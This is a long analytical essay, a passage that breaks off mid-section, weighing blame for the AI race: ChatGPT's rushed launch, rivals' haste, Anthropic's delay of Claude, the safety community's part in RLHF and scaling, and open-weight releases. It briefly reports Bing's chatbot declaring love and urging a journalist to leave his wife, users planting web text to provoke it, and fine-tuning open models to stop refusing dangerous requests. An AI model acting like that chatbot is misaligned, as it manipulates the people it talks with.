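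Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day. In Google's advertisement, Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Huxiu puts the resulting fall in the company's market value at more than $100 billion. Bing's chatbot told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Longer testing might well have caught this problem, which Microsoft responded to by limiting the length of conversations.

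Microsoft and Google appear to have relaxed their caution on purpose. The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) reproduces an account of an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that speed was "even more important than ever" and that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

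Five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". He presumably stood by these remarks, because Mallaby let him veto direct quotations, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026).

The comparison with war makes Google's response sound too much like self-defence. A country facing tanks may have to act within hours to save lives, but Google was protecting a very profitable search business, and the threat to that business was uncertain. Dexter Thillien, a technology analyst, told O'Brien that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, too outdated and too expensive to put Google's search at serious risk. Google's executives were under real pressure from investors, but they could still choose how much testing to skip.

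Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is more likely than Altman to have provoked Google deliberately. When he launched the new Bing, he said he wanted Google to show that it could dance, and wanted people to know that Microsoft had made it dance. That comes close to inducing a response. But he probably wanted Google to spend money and lose some profit, not to release something unsafe. Stringer, by contrast, wanted the very thing that made Omar's act wrong.

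### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

OpenAI's leaders seem to have an excellent excuse. If they expected a few thousand likes, they can't have expected Google to declare an emergency.

But OpenAI's leaders launched ChatGPT because of a rumour about a competitor, so they knew from their own behaviour that a company might rush out a chatbot to avoid being upstaged. They had little reason to assume Google would react more calmly to an actual product than they had to a rumoured one. OpenAI had also warned of a race in its 2018 charter. Given what had happened to Meta's models, its leaders could reasonably have thought a strong reaction unlikely, but not impossible.

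Another charge is that OpenAI took advantage of other companies' restraint. According to Rosa Del Mar's summary of an interview with Mallaby, DeepMind and Anthropic were reluctant to release chatbots that might be offensive or make things up, and rivals considered OpenAI's launch opportunistic and unfair. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

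This charge would be stronger if the companies had agreed to wait, but nobody has reported such an agreement, and Meta had already released BlenderBot and Galactica to the public. Those releases didn't provoke rivals because they were unpopular. If BlenderBot had been a hit, we might now be asking whether Meta intensified the race. People therefore judge OpenAI and Meta differently partly because of luck, as they do DeepMind and Vicarious.

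OpenAI's defenders have several other points in its favour:

- ChatGPT was a lawful product, and its main competitors were some of the richest companies in the world, with large legal and safety teams of their own.
- The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already available to OpenAI's business customers. The launch gave the public a convenient way to use it but did not create a new capability.
- The launch made the public and governments aware of how far AI had come, and within a year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.
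- People were able to get used to a weaker chatbot before they met a stronger one.

The argument about awareness is the strongest of these. Legislators can't respond to a technology they have never heard of, and they probably learned more from a chatbot that anyone could try than they would have from research papers. It is less clear that OpenAI deserves much credit for this, because it reportedly launched ChatGPT to compete with rivals and get feedback. Altman also worried that too much excitement would provoke a regulatory backlash. When Brockman announced in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet.

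Gradual exposure is a good idea, but the launch gave people only three and a half months with ChatGPT before GPT-4 arrived. If the launch also led Google and Microsoft to release their chatbots sooner than they should have, people may have had less time to adjust overall.

A later remark by Pichai also weakens the case against OpenAI. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He also admitted that the product still had many problems in 2022. If he is right, ChatGPT changed the date of Google's chatbot by months at most. This fits the estimates by Christiano and Habryka, who thought the launch had brought AGI forward by weeks. But Pichai has an obvious interest in denying that a much smaller company surprised him, and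 after three years he may remember Google's plan as better than it was. Even if OpenAI barely changed the date, it may have affected how carefully Google prepared for the launch of its own chatbot.

On this evidence, OpenAI's decision to offer the public a chatbot was fairly easy to defend, but its decision to do so in two weeks because of a rumour was not. Telling the board and the safety staff would have had almost no downside. Waiting until March, as OpenAI had considered doing, would have risked letting Anthropic get the attention instead, but that would have been a small loss if the alternative might be a race. Google and Microsoft have less excuse for their haste than OpenAI has for provoking it, because they knew that their chatbots had serious faults, whereas OpenAI could only guess how its competitors would react.

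### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said the company had held it back because it worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that "probably the world gained a few months".

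If Anthropic feared an arms race in 2022, OpenAI could have feared one too, since the two companies had similar technology and Anthropic's founders had recently worked at OpenAI. Hindsight might have influenced Amodei's 2026 account, but others were already describing the decision in similar terms by October 2023.

That month Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or acts for which the sender will pay a price if they don't keep their word. Anyone can claim to care about safety, but a claim is more credible if it would be expensive to fake. The paper describes four kinds of cost:

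| Kind of cost | How it makes a signal credible | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
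| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front but can recover the money over time | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner class Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover. They write that Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. OpenAI had also sent a signal by publishing a detailed report on GPT-4's risks, but they argue that the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it.

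Toner was still on OpenAI's board, and Altman was unhappy with her. Futurism reports that he told her the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, was investigating the company. In an email about their conversation, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

He had a point, because a company may reasonably expect its directors to raise criticisms privately first, especially during an investigation. But his objection is about who published the comparison and when, and doesn't show that the comparison was wrong. Toner also had less influence over OpenAI's launches than her title suggests, since she learned about the most important one on Twitter.

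A better objection to the comparison is that Anthropic's signal failed to reach OpenAI, the company that most needed it. In November 2022 OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had a chatbot but apparently not that Anthropic meant to hold it back, and a decision OpenAI didn't know about could not reassure it. A public promise to wait would have made it harder for Anthropic to change its mind and given Altman less reason to hurry, but it would also have revealed to everyone that Anthropic had a chatbot worth holding back.

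Anthropic also held Claude back only until another company had released a chatbot. Amodei said that the arms race had begun by then and Anthropic was free to release its own. The safety policy that Anthropic revised in February 2026 has a similar rule. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the company will now delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believes it has a "significant lead". This may be sensible if a delay by a company that is behind protects nobody. But it lets a competitor end Anthropic's caution by catching up, and Anthropic would still be responsible for choosing to go ahead.

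### The same case in reverse

On 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and put it into its search engine faster than any previous model. Goldman reports that Altman, in a memo, moved resources towards improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. He also promised a new reasoning model the following week, which had done better than Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

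In 2025 Google provoked OpenAI into haste, so anyone who blames OpenAI for Google's haste in 2022 needs to explain whether Google was to blame this time.

If being able to predict a rival's haste were enough to make a company blameworthy, Google would be more to blame in 2025 than OpenAI was in 2022. OpenAI's staff had expected ChatGPT to attract little attention, but by 2025 everyone in the industry knew how a leading company reacts when a competitor overtakes it.

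That seems wrong, mainly because OpenAI was much less cautious when Gemini 3 came out than Google had been when ChatGPT did. In November 2022 Google was publicly declining to release a chatbot, and three months later it was advertising one. By November 2025 OpenAI had been racing for years and would have released another model soon in any case. Gemini 3 may have changed which projects OpenAI's staff worked on that December, but it did not cause the company to start racing.

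The two emergencies also differed in what each company gave up. Delaying advertisements to improve a product is not a safety problem and might benefit users. Cutting short testing of its new model to release it within a week would be one, but the memo as reported doesn't show that OpenAI did this. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, there was direct evidence that companies had pushed safety concerns aside.

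If we passed the blame for OpenAI's haste back to Google, we would then have to pass it on to OpenAI, because Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. OpenAI would be to blame for provoking itself. It could in turn pass the blame back to Anthropic, whose chatbot had prompted the launch of ChatGPT, even though Anthropic had kept that chatbot off the market to avoid a race.

We can avoid this absurd result by asking whether each company took an unreasonable risk, given what it knew at the time. Anthropic could not easily have foreseen that a false rumour about an unreleased chatbot would set off a launch. OpenAI could have foreseen some risk of a race and had easy ways to reduce it. Google in 2025 could predict OpenAI's reaction, but holding Gemini 3 back would probably have done the world little good unless its rivals had agreed to hold back too.

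OpenAI was free to let Google lead for a while. With 800 million weekly users, it was not about to disappear. It was counting on raising another $100 billion, and investors might have been less willing to provide the money if it had fallen behind. But OpenAI had chosen to depend on that money, and Google wasn't responsible for that choice.

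## Acceleration by people who wanted AI to be safe

Much of the technology behind ChatGPT came from researchers in the AI safety community who worried that AI might kill everyone. This community is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, and with the rationalists, a group centered on the forum LessWrong. Some critics think the AI safety community did more than anyone else to speed up AI development.

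Ngo, who is a member himself, describes the community's plan as advancing alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, faster than capabilities. The charge is that its members did the opposite, in four ways:

- Their warnings about AGI inspired people to build it.
- They gave AI companies founders, money and staff.
- Their research, above all on RLHF, turned language models into products that could be sold.
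- Their arguments persuaded careful people that building bigger models was good for safety.

Different people did these things. The engineers who trained GPT-3 were not the people who wrote about the dangers of AI in 2008 or the people who frightened Elon Musk into founding OpenAI.

Two of the main accusers complain that the AI safety community failed by its own standard, but they don't claim that the acceleration did harm. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, sees no good reason to expect AGI soon. If he did expect it, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decay further. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. He adds that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they want can't be trusted with great power.

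### Warnings that inspired builders

The community told people that superintelligence was achievable and would be immensely powerful. Landau-Taylor argues that this belief inspired the founding of OpenAI and its competitors. In 2015, Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Within a year, both had co-founded OpenAI.

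The sequence alone proves little, since people who already care about AI are the most likely to attend such a conference. But Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before, and he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight because he feared what Google might build. If nobody had persuaded him that AGI was possible and dangerous, he would have had little reason to fund OpenAI. So the warnings probably helped cause its founding. They can't explain the bidding for Geoffrey Hinton's team in 2012, because companies had good commercial reasons to bid.

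Some of the people warning about AI recognized that their warnings might accelerate it. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013 whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research they opposed. One of them then ran MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. By his account, both knew the argument and thought such a result entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh it. This is one man's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, but it is believable because Shulman had already discussed competition between countries over AI in 2009.

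Musk still chose freely to respond to a warning about AGI by paying people to build it. The people who warned him at most provoked that choice, and provoking someone is wrong only if it takes an unreasonable risk. Staying silent was also risky, because DeepMind already existed and hardly anyone outside the field was thinking about its goal of building AGI. The AI safety community is more open to criticism for giving Musk so few other ways to act on his fear.

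### Founders, money and staff

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that AI safety advocates had started the best AI companies and kept on "creating them and leading investment in them". He thought AI safety worked much like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, until Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron.

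People who wanted AI to be safe gave large sums to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky received a seat on its board. The grant was nearly as much as the $38 million that Musk gave, though small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, and Alexander thought most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed in the company's commitment to safety. From 2015, according to Landau-Taylor, effective altruists also invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences.

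Habryka accepts much of this charge. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quotes him saying the community had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He says he would feel better about a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though he is quite uncertain about this.

The donors cannot plead ignorance, because anyone who funds an AI company expects it to build AI. They need to show that they got something worth the acceleration, and they mainly hoped for influence. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists six political struggles involving OpenAI, including the departures of Musk and the Amodeis and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. It counts only two as victories for people concerned about safety. In one of these, it took pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general to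 stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company and to keep the non-profit's right to overrule the business on safety. The donors gained some influence, but much less than they had reason to want.

### From safety research to products

The route from research to product began with the real safety problem of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Around 2018, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind each proposed a form of this supervision, called scalable oversight. In Irving's version, two AIs debate and a person judges. All three regarded RLHF as a first step, but according to *What just happened?*, the next step more or less never came.

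OpenAI's researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments. They then applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI that year and remembers Schulman justifying the project on safety grounds, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined Schulman. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

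Irving took the same interests to DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis doubted that language alone could lead to AGI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he couldn't tell his new colleagues. Instead, he reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that text already contains what people have learned from the physical world. With Jack Rae, he then started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important to Gemini's development.

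Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", described an assistant that its researchers had built so they could try to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds it absurd that Anthropic called this tackling alignment directly. The researchers had a point, because nobody can test whether a method makes an assistant honest without an assistant. But the assistant's successor was Claude, and the project, which began as safety research, intensified the race before Anthropic sold anything. A false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

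Ngo sees very little difference between OpenAI's work on RLHF and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. One commenter on his post explained that the two are hard to separate because a company can't release a model that behaves badly, and without releasing models it will struggle to pay for the next one. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agrees that alignment research will inevitably make AI easier to sell, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment. In the same discussion, he mentioned engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective.

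That overlap can also be a reason to work on something else. Another commenter argued that companies will fix whatever hurts their sales, so a safety researcher who fixes it first mostly makes the next model come out sooner. Problems that don't yet hurt anyone's sales get much less attention. Replying to a similar criticism, Marks said that researchers can't skip the simple methods. If debate seemed to work and nobody had tried plain RLHF, the improvement might have come entirely from the human ratings rather than the debate.

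### Was RLHF decisive?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example conversations. He thinks earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. If he is right, his work on RLHF did little to bring about the chatbot boom.

Against this, *What just happened?* cites OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. Hired raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. How strongly this supports RLHF depends on how the larger model was trained, because InstructGPT had learned from example answers as well as from ratings. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows that teaching a model to follow instructions is useful, which Christiano never denied.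 The result could show that RLHF beats imitation only if the larger model had also had supervised training. Ngo says that it had, but OpenAI, in the sentence he quotes, calls it only a GPT-3 model.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also suspected that the small model had learned the particular tastes of the people rating it. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much. When another commenter pressed him, he accepted that it might bring the advantage "a long way down".

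Bing's chatbot is the other main piece of evidence. Microsoft apparently did not use RLHF on it, and within days it was declaring its love to a journalist. Habryka concluded in 2023 that supervised training was no substitute for RLHF in a commercial product. But that conclusion relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. The chatbot also repeated itself a lot, which Google's LaMDA and other models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have done the training badly. It could also read the web, where some users planted text to provoke it. Because Bing's chatbot differed from others in these ways too, we can't tell from it how much RLHF contributed.

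Hassabis, who had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was comparing networks trained with RLHF to raw networks without such training, so his remark doesn't settle the dispute either.

Christiano's best evidence was that two OpenAI models, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, differed only modestly in direct comparisons. One commenter suggested that RLHF might matter less for producing good answers than for preventing terrible ones. This would reconcile much of the evidence, because a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries more about its worst answers than its average ones. Meta, for example, withdrew Galactica after three days. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and less embarrassing, and so easier to launch. It is much less likely that a popular chatbot required RLHF, because imitating good conversations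 was an obvious thing to try.

The risk was partly foreseeable. Habryka says he argued for about two years before ChatGPT that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembers it, Christiano answered that if this were true, more commercially minded people would already be working on it. The inference was reasonable, but it should have carried less weight once OpenAI's customers were using InstructGPT.

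Ngo became less sure that the harm was predictable. A commenter told him that Yudkowsky, one of the community's best-known pessimists, had praised an early paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had mainly liked that the researchers realised the method breaks down if pushed too hard. Even so, Ngo wrote that the praise moved him a bit towards thinking RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time".

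### Safety as a reason to scale

Christiano has said that community members' part in training language models in the first place is a better argument that the community did harm. Alec Radford and Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving recalled in an interview for Mallaby's biography of Hassabis that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

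Scaling up language models probably did more than RLHF to start the race over them, because GPT-3 showed that spending more money on the same kind of model worked. Mallaby writes that the scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano turned out to be the "starting gun". But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Amodei's reason for scaling had some merit. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he now thinks he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, so some safety research did need much larger models. But if other companies were going to build those models anyway, safety researchers could have waited for them. Building them early helped only if it gave researchers more time to use them before AI became dangerous, which is far from certain.

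Some researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's existing approach, reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *What just happened?* questions whether they meant it, since researchers who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to add it to language models, but the alignment researchers at all three companies did so. This inference seems too quick, because someone can consider a text model trained on human ratings much safer than an agent trained from scratch to win at games. Marks thinks the DeepMind researchers' argument has held up well. Today's models write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor, and he credits this largely to their origin as language models.

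The overhang argument, that using up spare potential now prevents a more sudden jump later, has held up less well. Ngo complains that people applied it to whatever they wanted to speed up. They defended faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. Altman told him in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a possible overhang of chips. Ngo then heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would make any such overhang larger, and stopped believing that reducing the overhang had been Altman's real reason. Even Marks now considers the overhang arguments bad or half-baked.

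Companies now use a similar argument to justify training AI to do alignment research. Ngo expects this training to speed up capabilities research much more than its supporters think, because the two kinds of research need almost the same skills.

### Pessimization, or ordinary failure?

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. In the comments on an earlier post in the series, also titled *What just happened?*, he explained that pessimizing something means pushing it in the wrong direction, just as optimizing it means pushing it in the right one. The result doesn't have to be the worst possible.

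Ngo blames motivated reasoning. Nobody can check what would have happened if a researcher had stayed away from OpenAI, so a researcher who wants to work there can always imagine that staying away would make things worse. He says that prestige and money were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also thinks the community was too afraid of criticising powerful people to stop such reasoning from spreading.

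*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that the concept adds nothing, and that it is more useful to look at the ordinary reasons activists fail. One commenter on Ngo's earlier post offered two such reasons: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and anyone who draws attention to AGI will cause some people to race towards it. If that was unavoidable, the bad result doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

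Whether the community pushed in the wrong direction depends on the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI reaches some dangerous level in 2030 with half of the main safety problems solved. Without the community, AI would have reached that level in 2035 with a quarter solved. If the community had existed but its members had stayed out of AI companies, AI would have reached it in 2033 with two-thirds solved. In this example, the community left the world with less time than in either alternative. The world was better prepared than if the community had never existed, but worse prepared than if its members had stayed out of AI companies. A commenter on the later post argued that "pessimized" should mean doing worse than nothing, and thought the community as a whole had passed that test.

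Ngo's evidence about motives is also mixed. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, left for a small organisation that does theoretical work, which would be odd if they mainly wanted prestige. Ngo had cited Amodei's publication of research on scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve with size, as a sign that Amodei wouldn't make sacrifices for safety. Ngo withdrew this claim after one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and another reported hearing that Amodei opposed publishing it. Irving later wrote that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing this work were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", which suggests he had not hidden the problem from himself.

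Marks asked Ngo for a more careful account of what the research had achieved. Marks follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, and said he would change it if theirs had made things worse. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably weigh the research's benefits against its harms, and that he cared more about how much people had been rationalising. Without that comparison, Ngo can show that the community's reasoning was unreliable, but not that its work did more harm than good.

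### What the community gained

If the community gets the blame for the laboratories, it should also get credit for much of the field that studies their dangers. A commenter on *What just happened?* asked what the world would look like if everyone worried about extinction had avoided AI work fifteen years ago. In that world, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have made progress, but more slowly. No head of an AI company would have publicly acknowledged the danger, and anyone who raised it with a senator would have seemed a complete outsider.

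Safety-minded staff also changed what companies were willing to discuss. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that around 2018 the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. It took months of internal lobbying to change this. The arrival of safety researchers helped, including Irving, who also pushed DeepMind into language models.

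Alexander argued for staying on good terms with AI companies and called the case for "betraying" them "pretty slim". He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were the ones capable of shame, and that others would take their place. He asked whether we would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He also pointed out that the friendly companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. If the AI safety community turned on these companies, he warned, AI researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

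His dates were made up, and he admitted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. The choice also looks different if the leading company shortens the gap by showing everyone else what to build, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. And staying friendly made it harder to object. Ngo once strong-downvoted a LessWrong post that criticised the community's silence about AGI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He says he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was.

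The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that the community had a great deal of influence and congratulates it. On Marginal Revolution he wrote that without progress in AI there would be "no real interest in safety issues". He is partly right, since far more people took AI safety seriously after ChatGPT. But people also take more interest in safety when danger grows, and that doesn't justify increasing the danger. Cowen's praise is more useful as evidence that the community helped cause AI progress, because he welcomes that progress and so has no reason to blame anyone for it.

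Ngo proposes that people in the field act as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. He thinks someone who did this would be much less likely to join a dangerous company in the hope of reducing its harm. But the rule can also support joining, because if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, only people who don't fear it will build it. Whether the rule favors joining depends on how much the worried people speed up the work and how much safer they make it, both of which are hard to estimate.

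### Can a loose community be to blame?

A company can be to blame as a company, because it has directors who can consider objections and change course. The AI safety community has no directors or list of members. One commenter on Ngo's post wrote that "There is no actual community", only a messy network of ideas, relationships and money. Saying that the community sped up AI can only be shorthand for what its members did, separately or together.

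Some people who wanted AI to be safe held back work that might have sped it up. MIRI decided to keep its research private by default, partly because the research might help people build more capable AI. A researcher known as Janus knew that models reason better if they write out their steps more than a year before this became common knowledge. Ngo understands that she avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague had similar ideas in early 2023 and did not write them up. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. As Kulveit says, people get almost no credit for actions they don't take. Outsiders who judge the community by its famous members will therefore overlook many of those who held back.

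It would be unfair to blame people who wanted AI to be safe for GPT-3 or ChatGPT. But members of a loose group can still share the blame for something they failed to do together, like two workers who each kept reading a magazine instead of pressing a button together. The community could have made it normal to criticise AI companies in public, and hardly anyone tried before ChatGPT. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that holding leaders to account would probably have shown only how little power the community had. This lack of power is a good reason not to blame its members for failing to stop OpenAI, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet, because people can criticise a company's reasoning without having any power over the company.

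Blame for that silence should depend on what each person knew and how many people would have listened to them. A student who read LessWrong in 2019 had no idea what OpenAI was about to train, while Christiano knew a good deal and had many admirers. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scaling inside the company, so the decision was not his fault. But Ngo can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and thinks people trusted the company's strategy more because someone so thoughtful was working on it. Ngo says he did no better himself, and singles Christiano out only because Christiano had the most influence.

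## Irreversible release: open-weight models from LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

A company that publishes a model's weights can't reverse the decision, because it has no way to get the copies back. Janus, who kept quiet about having models write out their reasoning, could have changed her mind at any time. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and somebody leaked them about a week later. Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others have since deliberately published the weights of stronger models. Critics accuse them of intensifying the AI race by helping companies that are behind and alarming those that are ahead.

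### What a company gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, ban a fraudster, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. It doesn't know who has them, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Competitors can start improving the model the same day, without paying to train a similar one. Unlike ChatGPT's launch, which mostly provoked OpenAI's rivals, publishing weights also helps rivals build competing models.

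Irreversibility seems to raise the standard of care. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model will help criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If the company keeps the model on its servers and needs two months to detect the problem and withdraw the model, the expected damage is $2 million. If it publishes the weights and criminals use them for two years, the expected damage is $24 million. A test that catches half of all dangerous models is then worth $12 million before an open release, but only $1 million before a reversible one. Waiting is also worth more before an open release, because a company that holds its weights back can still publish them next month.

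But permanence is also much of why users want open-weight models. A hospital or university with its own copy needn't worry that the developer will alter the model, raise the price or cut off access. So irreversibility is a good reason to test a model more before publishing it, but a weaker reason never to publish it.

The irreversibility of an open-weight release matters less to the race than to misuse. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off in December 2022, but Google would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot. Weights go out of date, so few criminals would now choose the 2023 LLaMA, though the competition it encouraged continues.

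### A leak that Meta could have expected

Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked. According to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, the leak gave developers around the world full access to a GPT-level model for the first time. In June 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it. In their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they wrote that the model spread "regrettably, but predictably". They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and saw no sign of a meaningful risk assessment.

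Whoever leaked the weights broke Meta's terms and is to blame, but this does not reduce Meta's own responsibility, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Meta also didn't need to know who would choose to leak the model in order to expect a leak. If each approved researcher independently had a 0.5% chance of passing on the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 100 researchers and over 99% with 1,000.

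Meta had other ways to share the model. The senators asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers, which would have prevented the leak but also some of the research. Meta could also have marked each copy to trace a leak, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix faults, and that closed ones may entrench large companies. They objected to how little care Meta had taken, which is easier to defend than an objection to openness.

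A limited release that leaks can be worse than an open release or no release at all. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. Stanford researchers, for example, spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an assistant called Alpaca, then held back its weights while they talked to Meta.

In July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 and let most companies use it commercially. Meta released the weights itself this time, so it did not share responsibility with a leaker. Zuckerberg explained his reasons most fully in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, as its apps depend on Apple's phones. Selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also argued that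 openness would spread power more widely and make AI safer, and that keeping models closed would not keep them from China for long because they were easy to steal.

These reasons are compatible, but the commercial ones would have been enough by themselves. Meta gained from making its rivals' main product cheap. There is nothing wrong with that in an ordinary market, where it benefits customers. But if AGI is as dangerous as many of its developers believe, Meta was putting pressure on companies whose haste could hurt everyone.

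### What followers gained

The evidence that open weights help followers is good. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, it also published six smaller models, which it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and of Llama, from its American competitor Meta, on R1's answers. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that the American company Cursor, in turn, built a coding agent on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

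It is harder to tell how much of this catching up needed open weights. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distillation, or training on the outputs of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. He also said that Moonshot had used chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Anthropic does not publish Fable's weights. If Kratsios is right about the distillation, a leader can lose part of its advantage merely by selling access to its model, and a critic who attributes all of the followers' progress to open weights overstates their effect.

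### Whether the leaders sped up

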